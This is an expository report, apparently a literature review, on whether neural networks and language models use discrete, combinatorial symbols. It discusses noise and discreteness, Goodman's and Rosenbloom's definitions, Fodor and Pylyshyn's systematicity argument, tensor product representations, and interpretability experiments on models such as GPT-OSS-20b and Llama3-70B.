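Suppose a machine stores 0 and 1 as voltages of 0 and 1, and each copy adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A receiver reads anything above 0.5 as 1 and anything below it as 0. It makes a mistake only if the error exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

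When the machine makes copies of copies, resetting the voltage to exactly 0 or 1 each time gives every copy the same tiny risk of being misread. If the machine instead passes on the voltage it received, the errors accumulate. After *n* copies their standard deviation is 0.1 × √*n*, which is 0.5 after 25 copies, so the threshold is then only one standard deviation away.

| Number of copies | Risk of a wrong reading if the machine resets the voltage each time | Risk if it never does |
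|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| 25 | 0.0007% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 31% |

Without resetting, the risk approaches 50%, at which point the receiver might as well toss a coin.

The machine can reset a voltage only because it has a short list of permitted values. If the original voltage could be anything, a copy might arrive as 0.41 when the original was 0.37, and the error could not be detected from the copy. The permitted values must also be far enough apart relative to the noise. With ten equally spaced levels between 0 and 1, one for each decimal digit, neighbouring levels would be only 0.11 apart, and the receiver would misread more than half of all digits after a single copy.

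Lavagnino explains that the circuits in real computers constantly push voltages towards a high or a low extreme, and quotes Peter Gutmann's description of magnetic disks. Writing a 1 over a 0 leaves a value of about 0.95, while writing a 1 over another 1 leaves about 1.05. The drive reads both as 1, but a specialist with the right equipment can use the difference to find out what the disk held before.

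### Why arbitrary symbols need gaps

The noise example supports a more general argument. In *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* (2023), Lorello and Lippi say that symbols in Newell and Simon's sense are arbitrary (their shape has no relation to their meaning) and combine recursively (the result of one combination can be part of the next). They conclude that symbols must come from a discrete set. They do not spell out the reasoning, but it could go as follows.

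1. If a code resembles what it represents, a small error in the code causes a small error in the content. A thermometer that is off by a millimetre is off by perhaps half a degree.
2. Arbitrary codes offer no such protection. Someone who misreads "cat" as "car" is not slightly wrong about the animal. The reader therefore has to identify each symbol exactly.
3. Recursive combination requires the system to copy and read symbols again and again, so errors accumulate unless the system removes them.
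4. To remove errors, the system needs a set of permitted symbols with gaps between them.

When each symbol in an expression of 20 binary symbols has been through 25 copies, the whole expression is correct about 3% of the time without resetting and about 99.99% of the time with resetting.

In 1936, Alan Turing limited his machines to finitely many basic symbols because, he argued, if there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily small amounts. A speaker in *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) therefore supposes that analog computers use no symbols.

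The argument applies only to physical systems. Logicians study and prove theorems about languages with a separate name for every real number, but nobody could write all those names down so that a reader could tell them apart. The argument also depends on step 2. A system could instead give similar codes to words with similar meanings, so that noise would turn "swift" into something close to "fast". Neural networks often use such codes, and they can tolerate some noise without gaps between the codes. These codes are not arbitrary in Newell and Simon's sense, and whether they can still be symbols is part of the dispute.

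### Rosenbloom's minimal definition

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, builds discreteness into the definition of a symbol and drops almost everything else. He defines a computational symbol as an atom that does not consist of other atoms and is distinct from them. A symbol may also have any of these properties, but need not:

- composition, the ability to form expressions with other symbols
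- designation, the ability to stand for something inside or outside the system
- interpretation, the ability to designate a process that the system can carry out
- attached numbers, such as a probability or an activation, that affect how the system processes the symbol

Rosenbloom calls symbols with attached numbers hybrid, and uses them to revise Newell and Simon's hypothesis that physical symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. He thinks the success of neural networks and probabilistic models has weakened the case for both necessity and sufficiency. A traditional symbol system can simulate any numerical calculation, but perhaps not fast enough for a mind that must reason and do statistics at the same time, so it may not be sufficient. Neural networks also seem to work without traditional symbols, so such symbols may not be necessary. His Hybrid Symbol Systems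 Hypothesis is therefore that *hybrid* symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

Neural networks support this hypothesis only if they are hybrid symbol systems, and Rosenbloom argues that they are. We can apply his analysis to the small network from the beginning, with its input vector (1.0, 0.5). Each input unit is an atom, distinct from the other, and its activation is the number attached to it. The two units form a structure, the input vector. The link with weight 0.8 designates the process of multiplying by 0.8, and a hidden unit designates the process of adding its inputs and transforming the sum.

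In Rosenbloom's analysis, the atoms are the units, even though their activations vary continuously. This makes his definition very broad. By the same reasoning, a row of mercury thermometers is a structure of hybrid symbols, because each tube is separate from the others and has a temperature attached to it. Touretzky and Pomerleau's complaint about the "symbolist tent" applies here too. If nearly every machine with separate parts is a hybrid symbol system, it is hard to imagine an intelligent machine that would refute the hypothesis.

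Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, partly answers this objection by restating the definition. The atom is now the "essence" of a symbol, the part people should be able to agree is necessary, and the four optional properties describe the variations around it. Researchers can then ask which of these properties an intelligent system needs, and in which of its parts, instead of asking whether minds need symbols. In a feedforward network, for example, Rosenbloom finds designation in the input units and interpretation in the hidden and output units.

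That is a better research question, but asking it means giving up on using "symbolic" to tell systems apart. The agreement is also still hypothetical, because Rosenbloom worked from existing definitions and his own judgement. He acknowledges that a more formal consultation would be preferable.

### Pixels, sound samples and thermostats

A narrower notion of a symbol requires more than discreteness. A digital photograph, for example, is a grid of pixels, each stored in a common format as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of red, green and blue. These numbers satisfy both of Goodman's conditions, and a computer can copy them perfectly. As *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) points out, computers store pictures and videos in the same binary notation as documents and recipes.

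But image software mostly treats pixel values as amounts. To blur a picture, it might average neighbouring pixels, so that 100 and 104 both become 102. If someone first swapped the numbers 104 and 7 throughout the picture, the same averaging would give 53.5, and swapping the numbers back afterwards would not repair the result. The Tweety program, by contrast, worked as before when the programmer replaced `bird` with `G1` throughout, because it depends only on which names are the same.

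Digital sound is similar. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples per second for each of its two channels, and each sample has one of 65,536 levels. To halve the volume, a computer halves every sample, just as an analog amplifier halves a continuous voltage. To mix two recordings, it adds their samples. If one sample is 12,000 and the other is 5,000, the result is 17,000, and the two original numbers can't be recovered from that sum alone.

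Even a clearly nonsymbolic representation can be made discrete. Müller mentions James Blachowicz's example of a slide rule that clicks into fixed positions. The clicks let the user set and reset a length exactly, but the user still multiplies by placing one length next to another. In *Analog and Digital* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis used a similar example against Goodman. An analog computer might represent numbers by a resistor whose switch has a very large but finite number of positions, each of which adds a certain number of 1-ohm resistors to the circuit. Lewis considered this representation discrete but still analog.

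Müller disagrees about the word "analog". He gives the example of station clocks, where the same electrical signal can move a hand one step or increase a number by one. He concludes that a representation is digital if it is discrete. The choice of word doesn't matter much here because, under either usage, Lewis's resistor represents numbers by an amount of resistance, and no process takes expressions apart or rearranges them.

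An even simpler example is a two-state thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The gap between these temperatures stops it flickering between "on" and "off" and makes the two states very easy to tell apart. But the thermostat can't copy a state, store it elsewhere or combine it with another. Müller makes a similar point in *Representation in Digital Systems* (2008), using a building that men and women enter and leave. We could treat them as a binary input, but a typical building does nothing with this input, so it is not a digital system.

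Rosenbloom could reply that the thermostat's two states are symbols of the most basic kind, since he allows that any system with such atoms is a symbol system of some sort. That reply is consistent, but it means a system can be symbolic without being able to do any of the things people built Lisp programs and theorem provers to do.

### A codebook inside a neural network

Engineers can also make a neural network's own codes discrete. In vector quantisation, the network has a codebook, a numbered list of vectors, and replaces each vector it computes with the nearest one on the list. Suppose the codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the network computes (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances to the four entries are 0.73, 0.13, 1.13 and 0.53, so it uses the second entry, (1, 0). It would also replace (0.9, 0.2) with (1, 0), so the difference between the two original vectors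 has no effect on later steps.

This rounding makes training harder. The usual methods calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, but a small change in (0.8, 0.3) normally has no effect, because the nearest entry stays the same. Lorello and Lippi describe a common remedy, which is to ignore the rounding when calculating how to adjust the weights, as though the network had passed on its original vector. The adjustments can be misleading if the rounding changes the vector a lot.

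Codebooks have generated excellent images and sound, but Lorello and Lippi argue that work on discrete codes has neglected other properties that symbols should have, especially the ability to combine. They also want codes to be non-ambiguous, so that different things get different codes, and pure, so that each thing has as few codes as possible. Goodman's two conditions do not guarantee any of these properties. A codebook could satisfy both conditions and still give two photographs of the same cat different codes, or give a cat and a cushion the same code.

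Whether a sequence of codebook entries is symbolic depends on how a network uses it. With the same codebook, one network might turn the entries straight back into pixels, while another might learn rules about which entries can follow one another and reuse the same entry in many arrangements, as a grammar does with words.

### Discrete at which level?

Nearly all neural networks run on digital computers, which store their weights and activations as bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can take at most about 4.3 billion values, and the next value after 1 is roughly 1.00000012. Every activation therefore comes from a finite set of values. If that were enough, every digital neural network would meet the discreteness requirement, and so would every digital weather simulation.

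*The Neuro-Symbolic Conundrum* describes how hardware turns continuous voltages into bits, software uses groups of bits to approximate continuous numbers, and researchers then try to get discrete symbols back out of networks built from these numbers. A representation can thus be discrete at one level, practically continuous at the next and discrete again above that, so anyone who applies the discreteness test has to say which level they mean.

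Discreteness can seem to depend on how we choose to view a system. Turing wrote in 1950 that, strictly speaking, no machine moves in sudden jumps, but that it is useful to think of many machines as if they did. Haigh, in *Defining Digitalities I*, argues that being digital is a feature of how a person or machine reads an object, not of the object itself. Goodman's example of a clock dial, which Lavagnino discusses, fits this view. The hands move continuously, but most people read them only to the nearest minute.

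Müller agrees that almost anything has both continuous and discrete descriptions, but he does not think we can choose freely between them. He counts a state as digital if it belongs to a type that has a function in the system. A laptop contains binary states because its designers built it to use them, and someone who described only the voltages would miss how it works.

The later layers of a neural network respond to the activations of earlier ones, so researchers can test which differences in activation affect the network's behavior. In the small network described at the beginning, changing an input from 1.0 to 0.9 shifted the output slightly, so that difference mattered. The activations in Berkeley's logic network fall into separate bands, but as Müller notes, the distribution of the values cannot show whether they are digital. Researchers could test this by changing a unit's activation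 slightly within one band, then moving it into another. If only the move to another band changes how the network classifies the inference, the bands are discrete for the network.

### Continuous vectors and blended symbols

Santoro and colleagues challenge the idea that symbols have to be discrete. They point out that a continuous vector can belong to a discrete set. For example, a language model's vocabulary may contain 50,000 chunks of text, each with its own vector of decimal numbers. Those numbers could in principle take any value, but the vocabulary contains only 50,000 vectors.

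This is a good reply to anyone who thinks symbols cannot consist of continuous quantities, but it does not refute Goodman, who never required the marks themselves to be discrete. Spoken vowels, for example, vary continuously in length and pitch, yet listeners sort them into a small number of types.

Santoro and colleagues go further and conclude that anything can be a symbol to a fluent user. One of their examples is tone of voice, where pitch and volume can vary continuously and make the same word sound more or less sarcastic. A defender of discreteness could answer that the word is the symbol and the tone modifies it, like one of Rosenbloom's attached numbers. The two sides can't settle this until they agree on whether a symbol is whatever people interpret by convention or an element that a system can copy exactly.

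Paul Smolensky and his colleagues have developed a more difficult case, gradient symbols, in which a position such as "first consonant of the word" can hold a weighted blend, for example 0.7 of a *b* and 0.3 of a *p*. A neural network can store the whole structure as a single vector, using a tensor product representation. Speech errors are part of the motivation, because someone who says the wrong sound often also produces traces of the intended one.

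Another application is French pronunciation. The final *t* in *petit* is silent in *petit copain* but not in *petit ami*. Smolensky and Matthew Goldrick suggested in 2016 that such consonants are only partly active, and that the following word may add some activity. Suppose *petit* contributes 0.6 of a *t*, *ami* contributes 0.3, *copain* contributes nothing, and speakers pronounce the *t* only when the total exceeds 0.8. Then *petit ami* totals 0.9, so the *t* is pronounced, while *petit copain* stays at 0.6, so the *t* is silent.

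Gradient symbols do not fit Goodman's conditions easily. If the only characters are *b* and *p*, a blend of 0.7 *b* and 0.3 *p* belongs partly to both, so the scheme is not disjoint. If every blend is its own character, there is always another character between any two, so the scheme is dense. But the blends consist of sounds from a finite list and occupy definite positions. In Smolensky's models, a pressure towards discreteness also normally moves each position towards a single sound by the end of the computation. Gradient symbols are therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that every state of a symbolic system must be discrete, but a weak one to the claim that the system must have a discrete inventory.

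A third challenge comes from philosophy of mind. According to the language of thought hypothesis, some thinking uses representations that have parts like the subjects and predicates of a sentence. In Fodor's version, which is the best known, these representations are digital. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) argues that evidence about the brain rules this version out. He believes some neural representations are language-like but not digital, and that the brain's operations on them depend on many features besides their grammatical structure.

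If Piccinini is right, a system can combine representations in a language-like way without digital elements. But he does not offer a detailed model of how this would work, so it is hard to check whether such a brain would still need something like a discrete inventory. The brain has long been hard to classify as digital or analog. Lavagnino recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann considered neurons mainly digital, since they either fire or do not, but also saw that many influences on them are not on or off. Von Neumann concluded that the brain works statistically, unlike either kind of computer.

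### Discrete does not mean one unit per item

Santoro and colleagues also object that people often define symbols as "discrete, localist representations", where "localist" means that each item has its own unit. Being discrete and being localist are separate properties, and there are representations with both, only one or neither.

| | A separate unit for each item | Items spread over several units |
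|---|---|---|
| Discrete | "Cat" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "mouse" is (0, 0, 1) | Computers store "A" as 1000001 and "C" as 1000011 |
| Continuous | One unit's activation rises with the temperature | Word vectors in which any small change is possible and affects later processing |

The standard computer code for letters is distributed in the sense used throughout this report, because each letter uses seven bits and each bit helps encode many letters. Computers still store text as discrete symbols. A neural network could therefore have discrete elements even if no single unit stands for "cat".

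Conversely, a unit can have one clear job without having a discrete code. This matters for Boleda's review of research on language models. She argues that the models combine symbolic and continuous processing, and that the way their units respond to inputs makes this possible. The sigmoid, a function that many older networks use, turns inputs of 0 and 1 into about 0.50 and 0.73, but inputs of 6 and 7 into about 0.998 and 0.999. It responds gradually in the middle and almost like a switch at the extremes, much as a computer's circuits push voltages towards high or low.

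Boleda counts a network's behaviour as near-discrete if a small part of the network helps cause the encoding or processing of a single piece of linguistic information in a way that people can interpret. Her examples include:

- In a translation system, changing the activation of one unit turned the French translation of "supported" from the past tense into the present. Changing another turned a Spanish phrase from feminine to masculine.
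- In the language model BERT, one attention head links possessives to their nouns. In a sentence about "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", it connects "its" almost exclusively with "plant".
- In GPT-2 small, several heads together complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name.

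These studies show that some grammatical information depends on small parts of a network, but they are weaker evidence for discreteness in Goodman's sense. French has no verb form halfway between *a appuyé* and *appuie*, so the translation has to switch abruptly at some point even if the unit represents tense as a continuous quantity. A better test would change the unit's activation in small steps and record the probability of each tense. Two flat stretches with a steep rise between them would suggest two discrete states, whereas a steady rise would suggest a continuous quantity.

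Boleda writes that her definition is, "ironically, fuzzy". She reports that gender and number were more widely distributed than tense in the translation system, and that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small had more than one function. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads partly took over their function. None of this rules out discrete codes, since the code for letters is also distributed and a computer can keep backup copies of a file. Her review is good evidence that language models process grammar in more specialised and rule-like ways than their architecture requires. Further measurements are needed to determine how sharply separate the underlying codes are.

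### A narrower requirement

Discreteness can still be a necessary condition if we apply it to the system's inventory of symbol types rather than to every physical state. A system that stores, copies and recombines arbitrary elements over many steps needs types that, at the level where we call it symbolic, its own processes can reliably tell apart. The elements may consist of continuous quantities spread over many units, and they may blend for a while before the system settles on one. But if the system could never sort them into types, it could not match two tokens of `human`, and the Socrates program would stop at its first step.

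Santoro and colleagues would still reject this requirement, because they think users and their conventions make something a symbol, whatever it is made of. Piccinini's nondigital language of thought may be an exception too, depending on how its parts keep their identity when they combine. A strict follower of Goodman, however, could refuse to call Smolensky's blends symbols until they have settled.

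## Combinatorial structure, and whether neural networks have it

A digital photograph consists of discrete numbers, but image software mostly averages and adds them. A theorem prover takes expressions apart and builds new ones, and the result depends on how the parts were arranged. This suggests another test, by which a representation is symbolic if it consists of reusable parts in positions and the processes that work on it respond to that structure.

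The test fits the clear cases well. In the Socrates program, `socrates` can fill the second position of both `(human socrates)` and `(mortal socrates)`, and the program finds it by its position. A mercury column has no parts that could change places. A slide rule comes closer, since its user joins two lengths to make a longer one, but the total length doesn't record which numbers were multiplied. A total of 0.778 could come from 2 × 3, 3 × 2 or 1 × 6.

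### The argument from systematicity

The best-known version of the test comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which defines "classical" models of the mind by two claims. The first is that mental representations are either atomic or built from other representations, and that the meaning of a complex one depends on its parts and how they are put together. The second is that mental processes apply to representations because of their structure. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P derives "A" from "A&B", and "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)".

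Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that can infer A from A&B. One writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains a token of "A", but the node labelled "A&B" has no part that stands for A. The node's label contains an "A", but the network would run the same way with any other labels. Spreading the node over many units would not by itself give it parts that stand for A and B, just as the dots of ink in a printed letter need not stand for anything.

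Their main argument against networks as models of the mind is about systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". We should expect this if people build both thoughts from the same parts in the same way. In a network with a separate node for each thought, the ability to understand both would be a coincidence, since the network could have one node without the other.

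*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand all 100 sentences. But if they then learn a new name, *z*, from the single sentence "F*z*", only the speaker who knows the rule will also understand "G*z*".

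*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) states the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument poses for supporters of neural networks. If networks can't explain the systematicity of thought, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to that theory. The second outcome would disappoint anyone who wanted to replace symbols with networks, but it would mean that the networks contain symbols.

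Russin and colleagues report two objections. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the argument relies on features that all neural networks share, including those that implement a classical symbol system. Everyone agrees that such networks are possible, so an argument that no neural network can be systematic must be wrong. Robert Hadley noted in 1997 that classical systems can be unsystematic too. A programmer could easily write a Lisp program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

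Chalmers's objection is convincing. Fodor and Pylyshyn still have a good argument against networks whose codes have no meaningful parts, but not against networks in general. Whether a particular network's codes have such parts is therefore an empirical question.

### Parts that can be recovered

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that a compositional representation does not have to literally contain its parts. Written sentences contain their words, an arrangement he called concatenative. In his view, a representation can also be compositional in a functional sense, if there are general and reliable procedures for building it from its parts and for getting them back.

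Gödel numbering, a technique from logic, is an example. Suppose A has the code 1, B has the code 2 and & has the code 3. To encode an expression with three signs, we use their codes, in order, as exponents of the first three prime numbers. "A&B" becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> × 5<sup>2</sup> = 1,350, and "B&A" becomes 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 540. The number 1,350 contains no token of "A". But every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who knows the codes can recover the expression exactly.

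Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected, also in 1990, that parts that are not actually there cannot cause anything. If a machine had to factorise 1,350 before every inference, the recovered expression would cause the inference, and the number would only store the expression. But a machine can respond to the structure without factorising the number. It can tell whether an expression starts with A by checking whether the number is divisible by 2 but not by 4. The result depends on which sign is in the first position, although the machine never writes down an "A".

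Literal containment is also less straightforward in computers than on paper. A Lisp list holds the addresses of its elements, which may be anywhere in memory, so a symbolic program need not keep the parts of an expression side by side. This does not refute Fodor and McLaughlin, because the tokens still exist in memory.

Van Gelder's version is the better test for neural networks, provided that we require its "general" procedure to work for combinations not used to construct it. Otherwise, a table with 100 entries could pass by recovering the parts of any 100 codes, even arbitrary ones.

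### Binding words to positions

Tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s, encode structure in vectors. They treat a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, assigned to roles, such as subject and object.

Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1). If a network adds the word vectors, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). We can leave out the verb because it adds the same vector to both. The sum, like a count of the words, does not record which animal does the chasing.

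To keep this information, we also need vectors for the roles, say (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. We bind a word to its role by multiplying each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector. This operation, the tensor product, is written ⊗ and gives a grid of numbers. For "cats" as subject, the first row is 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) and the second is 0 × (1, 1) = (0, 0). We then add the grids for the two words.

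| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 0) | (1, −1), (1, 1) |

The two sentences now have different sums. To find the subject, we multiply each row by (0.5, 0.5) and add the products. For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and the second gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The result, (1, 0), is the vector for "cats". The same calculation for "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1), the vector for "dogs".

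This works because multiplying (0.5, 0.5) in this way by the subject vector gives 1 and by the object vector gives 0, which removes the object. To recover the object, we use (0.5, −0.5) instead. Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that suitable vectors always exist if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow at most two such roles, so a separate role for the verb would require longer vectors.

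The version that researchers look for in neural networks adds one more step:

code = *W*(∑ *f<sub>i</sub>* ⊗ *r<sub>i</sub>*) + *b*

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of a filler, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of its role, and ∑ sums over all the pairs. *W* then takes weighted sums of the numbers in the grid, and *b* adds a constant to each result. This last step can make the structure invisible to people.

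For example, the sum for "cats chase dogs", written row by row, is (1, 1, 1, −1), and the sum for "dogs chase cats" is (1, −1, 1, 1). Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> be the four numbers in each sum, and suppose *W* and *b* turn them into *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>4</sub> + 3, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub> + 1, *x*<sub>3</sub> + 2*x*<sub>4</sub>, and *x*<sub>4</sub> + 2. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1, −1, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (6, −1, 3, 3).

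A single unit of a neural network can compute which animal is the subject from these numbers, though hardly anyone could tell by reading them. An output of 1 means that cats are the subject. With weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 2, the unit gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 1 for the first code and 3 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 6 + 2 = 0 for the second. It also correctly gives 1 for "cats chase cats", which has the code (5, 1, 0, 2), although we did not use this sentence to choose the weights.

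A network could avoid binding by learning a separate vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But 10,000 words and 50 positions would require 500,000 vectors instead of 10,050, and the vector for "hedgehog as subject" would not determine the vector for "hedgehog as object".

### Replacing a network's codes with a formula

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues reported that ordinary networks develop such codes in training. Their method has three steps:

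1. Record the vectors with which a trained network encodes its inputs.
2. Decide what the fillers and roles are, and adjust the vectors, *W* and *b* in the formula until its results are as close as possible to the network's vectors.
3. Give the formula's vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own, and count how often the entire output is still correct.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end. They used four types of network, three of which had to encode the whole list in one vector, and trained ten copies for each task. They then tried the formula with five ways of assigning roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

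| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

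The bag of words is a control. If every letter has the same role, the formula amounts to plain addition and loses the order.

The bidirectional roles worked best. For the recurrent networks that reversed lists, at least 99.98% of the outputs were still correct in each of the ten copies. Averages for the other combinations of network and task were also above 99%, except for one at 97.3%. The bag of words did badly on all three tasks, but it worked well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The method therefore does not find order in a network whose task does not depend on it.

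The good fit is also not just a result of having many adjustable numbers. The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional scheme, even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21. The formula is also quite restrictive, because each pair must make the same contribution whatever else is in the list. A network could compute far more complicated codes, so the formula was not guaranteed to fit.

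Language models are harder to test because they have a vector for every token rather than one for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, where a model has received all the words. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder the vector produced by the formula. In all seven models, the decoder perfectly reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" from the formula's vector. For sentences with more varied grammar, positions counted from both ends fitted much better than grammatical positions, so the vectors seem to record mainly the order of the words.

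These tests show what is in the vectors, but not whether the models use it. To test this in GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors at every layer with ones built from a role scheme, for all parts of the input that varied between problems. The model then did arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammatical tasks, such as turning statements into questions. With the best role scheme, its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. In this scheme, each token's vector contains information about the token and everything before it, with roles such as "adjective of the object".

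### Changing one part at a time

If a code consists of parts, we should be able to change one part without changing the others. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase cats" in the example above, we would subtract the contribution of "dogs" as object and add that of "cats" as object. McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of change like this to the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b. On average, the model responded as if it had received the altered input in 90.3% of cases.

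In one arithmetic problem, they replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × (−4) with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Other edits changed a role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, so the model should then continue as if the economists were polite. Moving adjectives this way worked in 98% of cases, and moving whole relative clauses worked in about 96%.

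Editing the vectors for a word was nearly enough to replace it, but moving a word also required editing the vectors for many later words. Information about structure is therefore spread more widely than information about word identity. These edits are the strongest evidence that the model uses the structure, because they leave most of each vector as the model produced it.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks combine words with roles systematically or have a separate code for each pair. They withheld certain pairs, such as C in third position, while fitting the formula, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If each pair had an unrelated code, the formula could place the letters from familiar pairs correctly but could place the rest only by chance. With *n* letters left for *n* places, the success rate would be at most 1/*n*!, which is one in two for two letters,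 one in six for three and one in 24 for four.

All the networks did better than this when several pairs were new, except the transformers that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. As a check, McCoy and colleagues ran the test on networks whose structure they knew. The formula worked for new pairs when the network combined letters and positions systematically, and failed otherwise.

This is close to Evans's test for the two speakers, except that the pairs were withheld only from the formula. The networks were trained on them, so the result shows that their codes are regular, but not that they can handle new combinations.

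### What a good fit leaves open

The experimenters had to supply the roles that the formula uses. When the formula encodes "polite" as an adjective of the object, a person or a parsing program has already worked out the grammar. The formula may therefore contain information that the network's vector has partly lost.

In one of McCoy and colleagues' most surprising results, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the vectors at GPT-OSS-20b's middle layer but 96% from the formula's vectors, although it had been trained only on the model's. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors have the structure in an imperfect form and that the formula supplies a clean version. This is plausible, since the decoder must have learned to rely on something both kinds of vector share. But the formula was also given the correct words and positions, so the 96% does not show how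 much information the model's own vectors contain.

A program can choose the roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. With hand-designed roles, the formula preserved at most 44% of the correct outputs, and only about 11% with bidirectional roles. With roles that a second network had learned, it preserved about 95%. A bad fit may therefore only mean that the researchers guessed the wrong roles. However, Soulos and colleagues also reported that models for encoding whole sentences did not capture compositional structure.

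Zhang and McCoy found a better fit for three newer sentence-encoding models, but they used only simple sentences with a subject, verb and object. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in these models' vectors. For three language models, they report only that it accounted for more than 60%. The unexplained variation may be noise, or information about something other than who did what to whom.

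A short symbolic program could solve McCoy and colleagues' tasks perfectly. Most ordinary uses of language are less regular, and nobody yet knows how much of the structure would appear in them. McCoy and colleagues used the full-stop vectors for all seven models, but tested problem-solving and edited the vectors during those tasks only in GPT-OSS-20b.

The formula describes the finished codes, not how a network produces or uses them, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks calculate tensor products. Their results are therefore limited evidence on the second half of the test, which requires processes that respond to structure. The edits show that later steps depend on the roles, but not how.

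### Attention heads that work with variables

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) directly examined how the language model Llama3-70B processes the ABA and ABB patterns used in the infant experiments. The model was given two examples made of random words and had to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time, and because the words were random, it could not have relied on which ones usually occur together.

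Yang and colleagues identified three groups of heads in the model's attention layers:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of an example with the first two. They pass on the position of the matching word rather than the word itself, which amounts to labelling the third word A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the labels from the two examples to predict whether A or B comes next.
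- In later layers, retrieval heads look up which word is A or B in the unfinished example and produce it.

This resembles how the Socrates program uses `?x`. The prediction concerns a variable, and a later step replaces the variable with its current value.

Yang and colleagues tested this account by moving activations between pairs of prompts. The last syllable, "ga", is an A in "ga ti ga" and a B in "ti ga ga". Moving a head's activation from one prompt to the other should make no difference if the head encodes only the syllable, but should shift the model towards the answer for the other pattern if it encodes the variable. The heads they had identified produced this shift. When they disabled these heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when they removed almost all the heads in the model.

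The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups depend mainly on whether a word is A or B, but they also contain some information about the word itself. Changing the words might therefore slightly change how Llama3-70B reasons, whereas renaming `human` made no difference to the Socrates program. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

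In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms develop. They calculated the average difference between a network's activations for ABA and ABB, added it to the activations for a new problem, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

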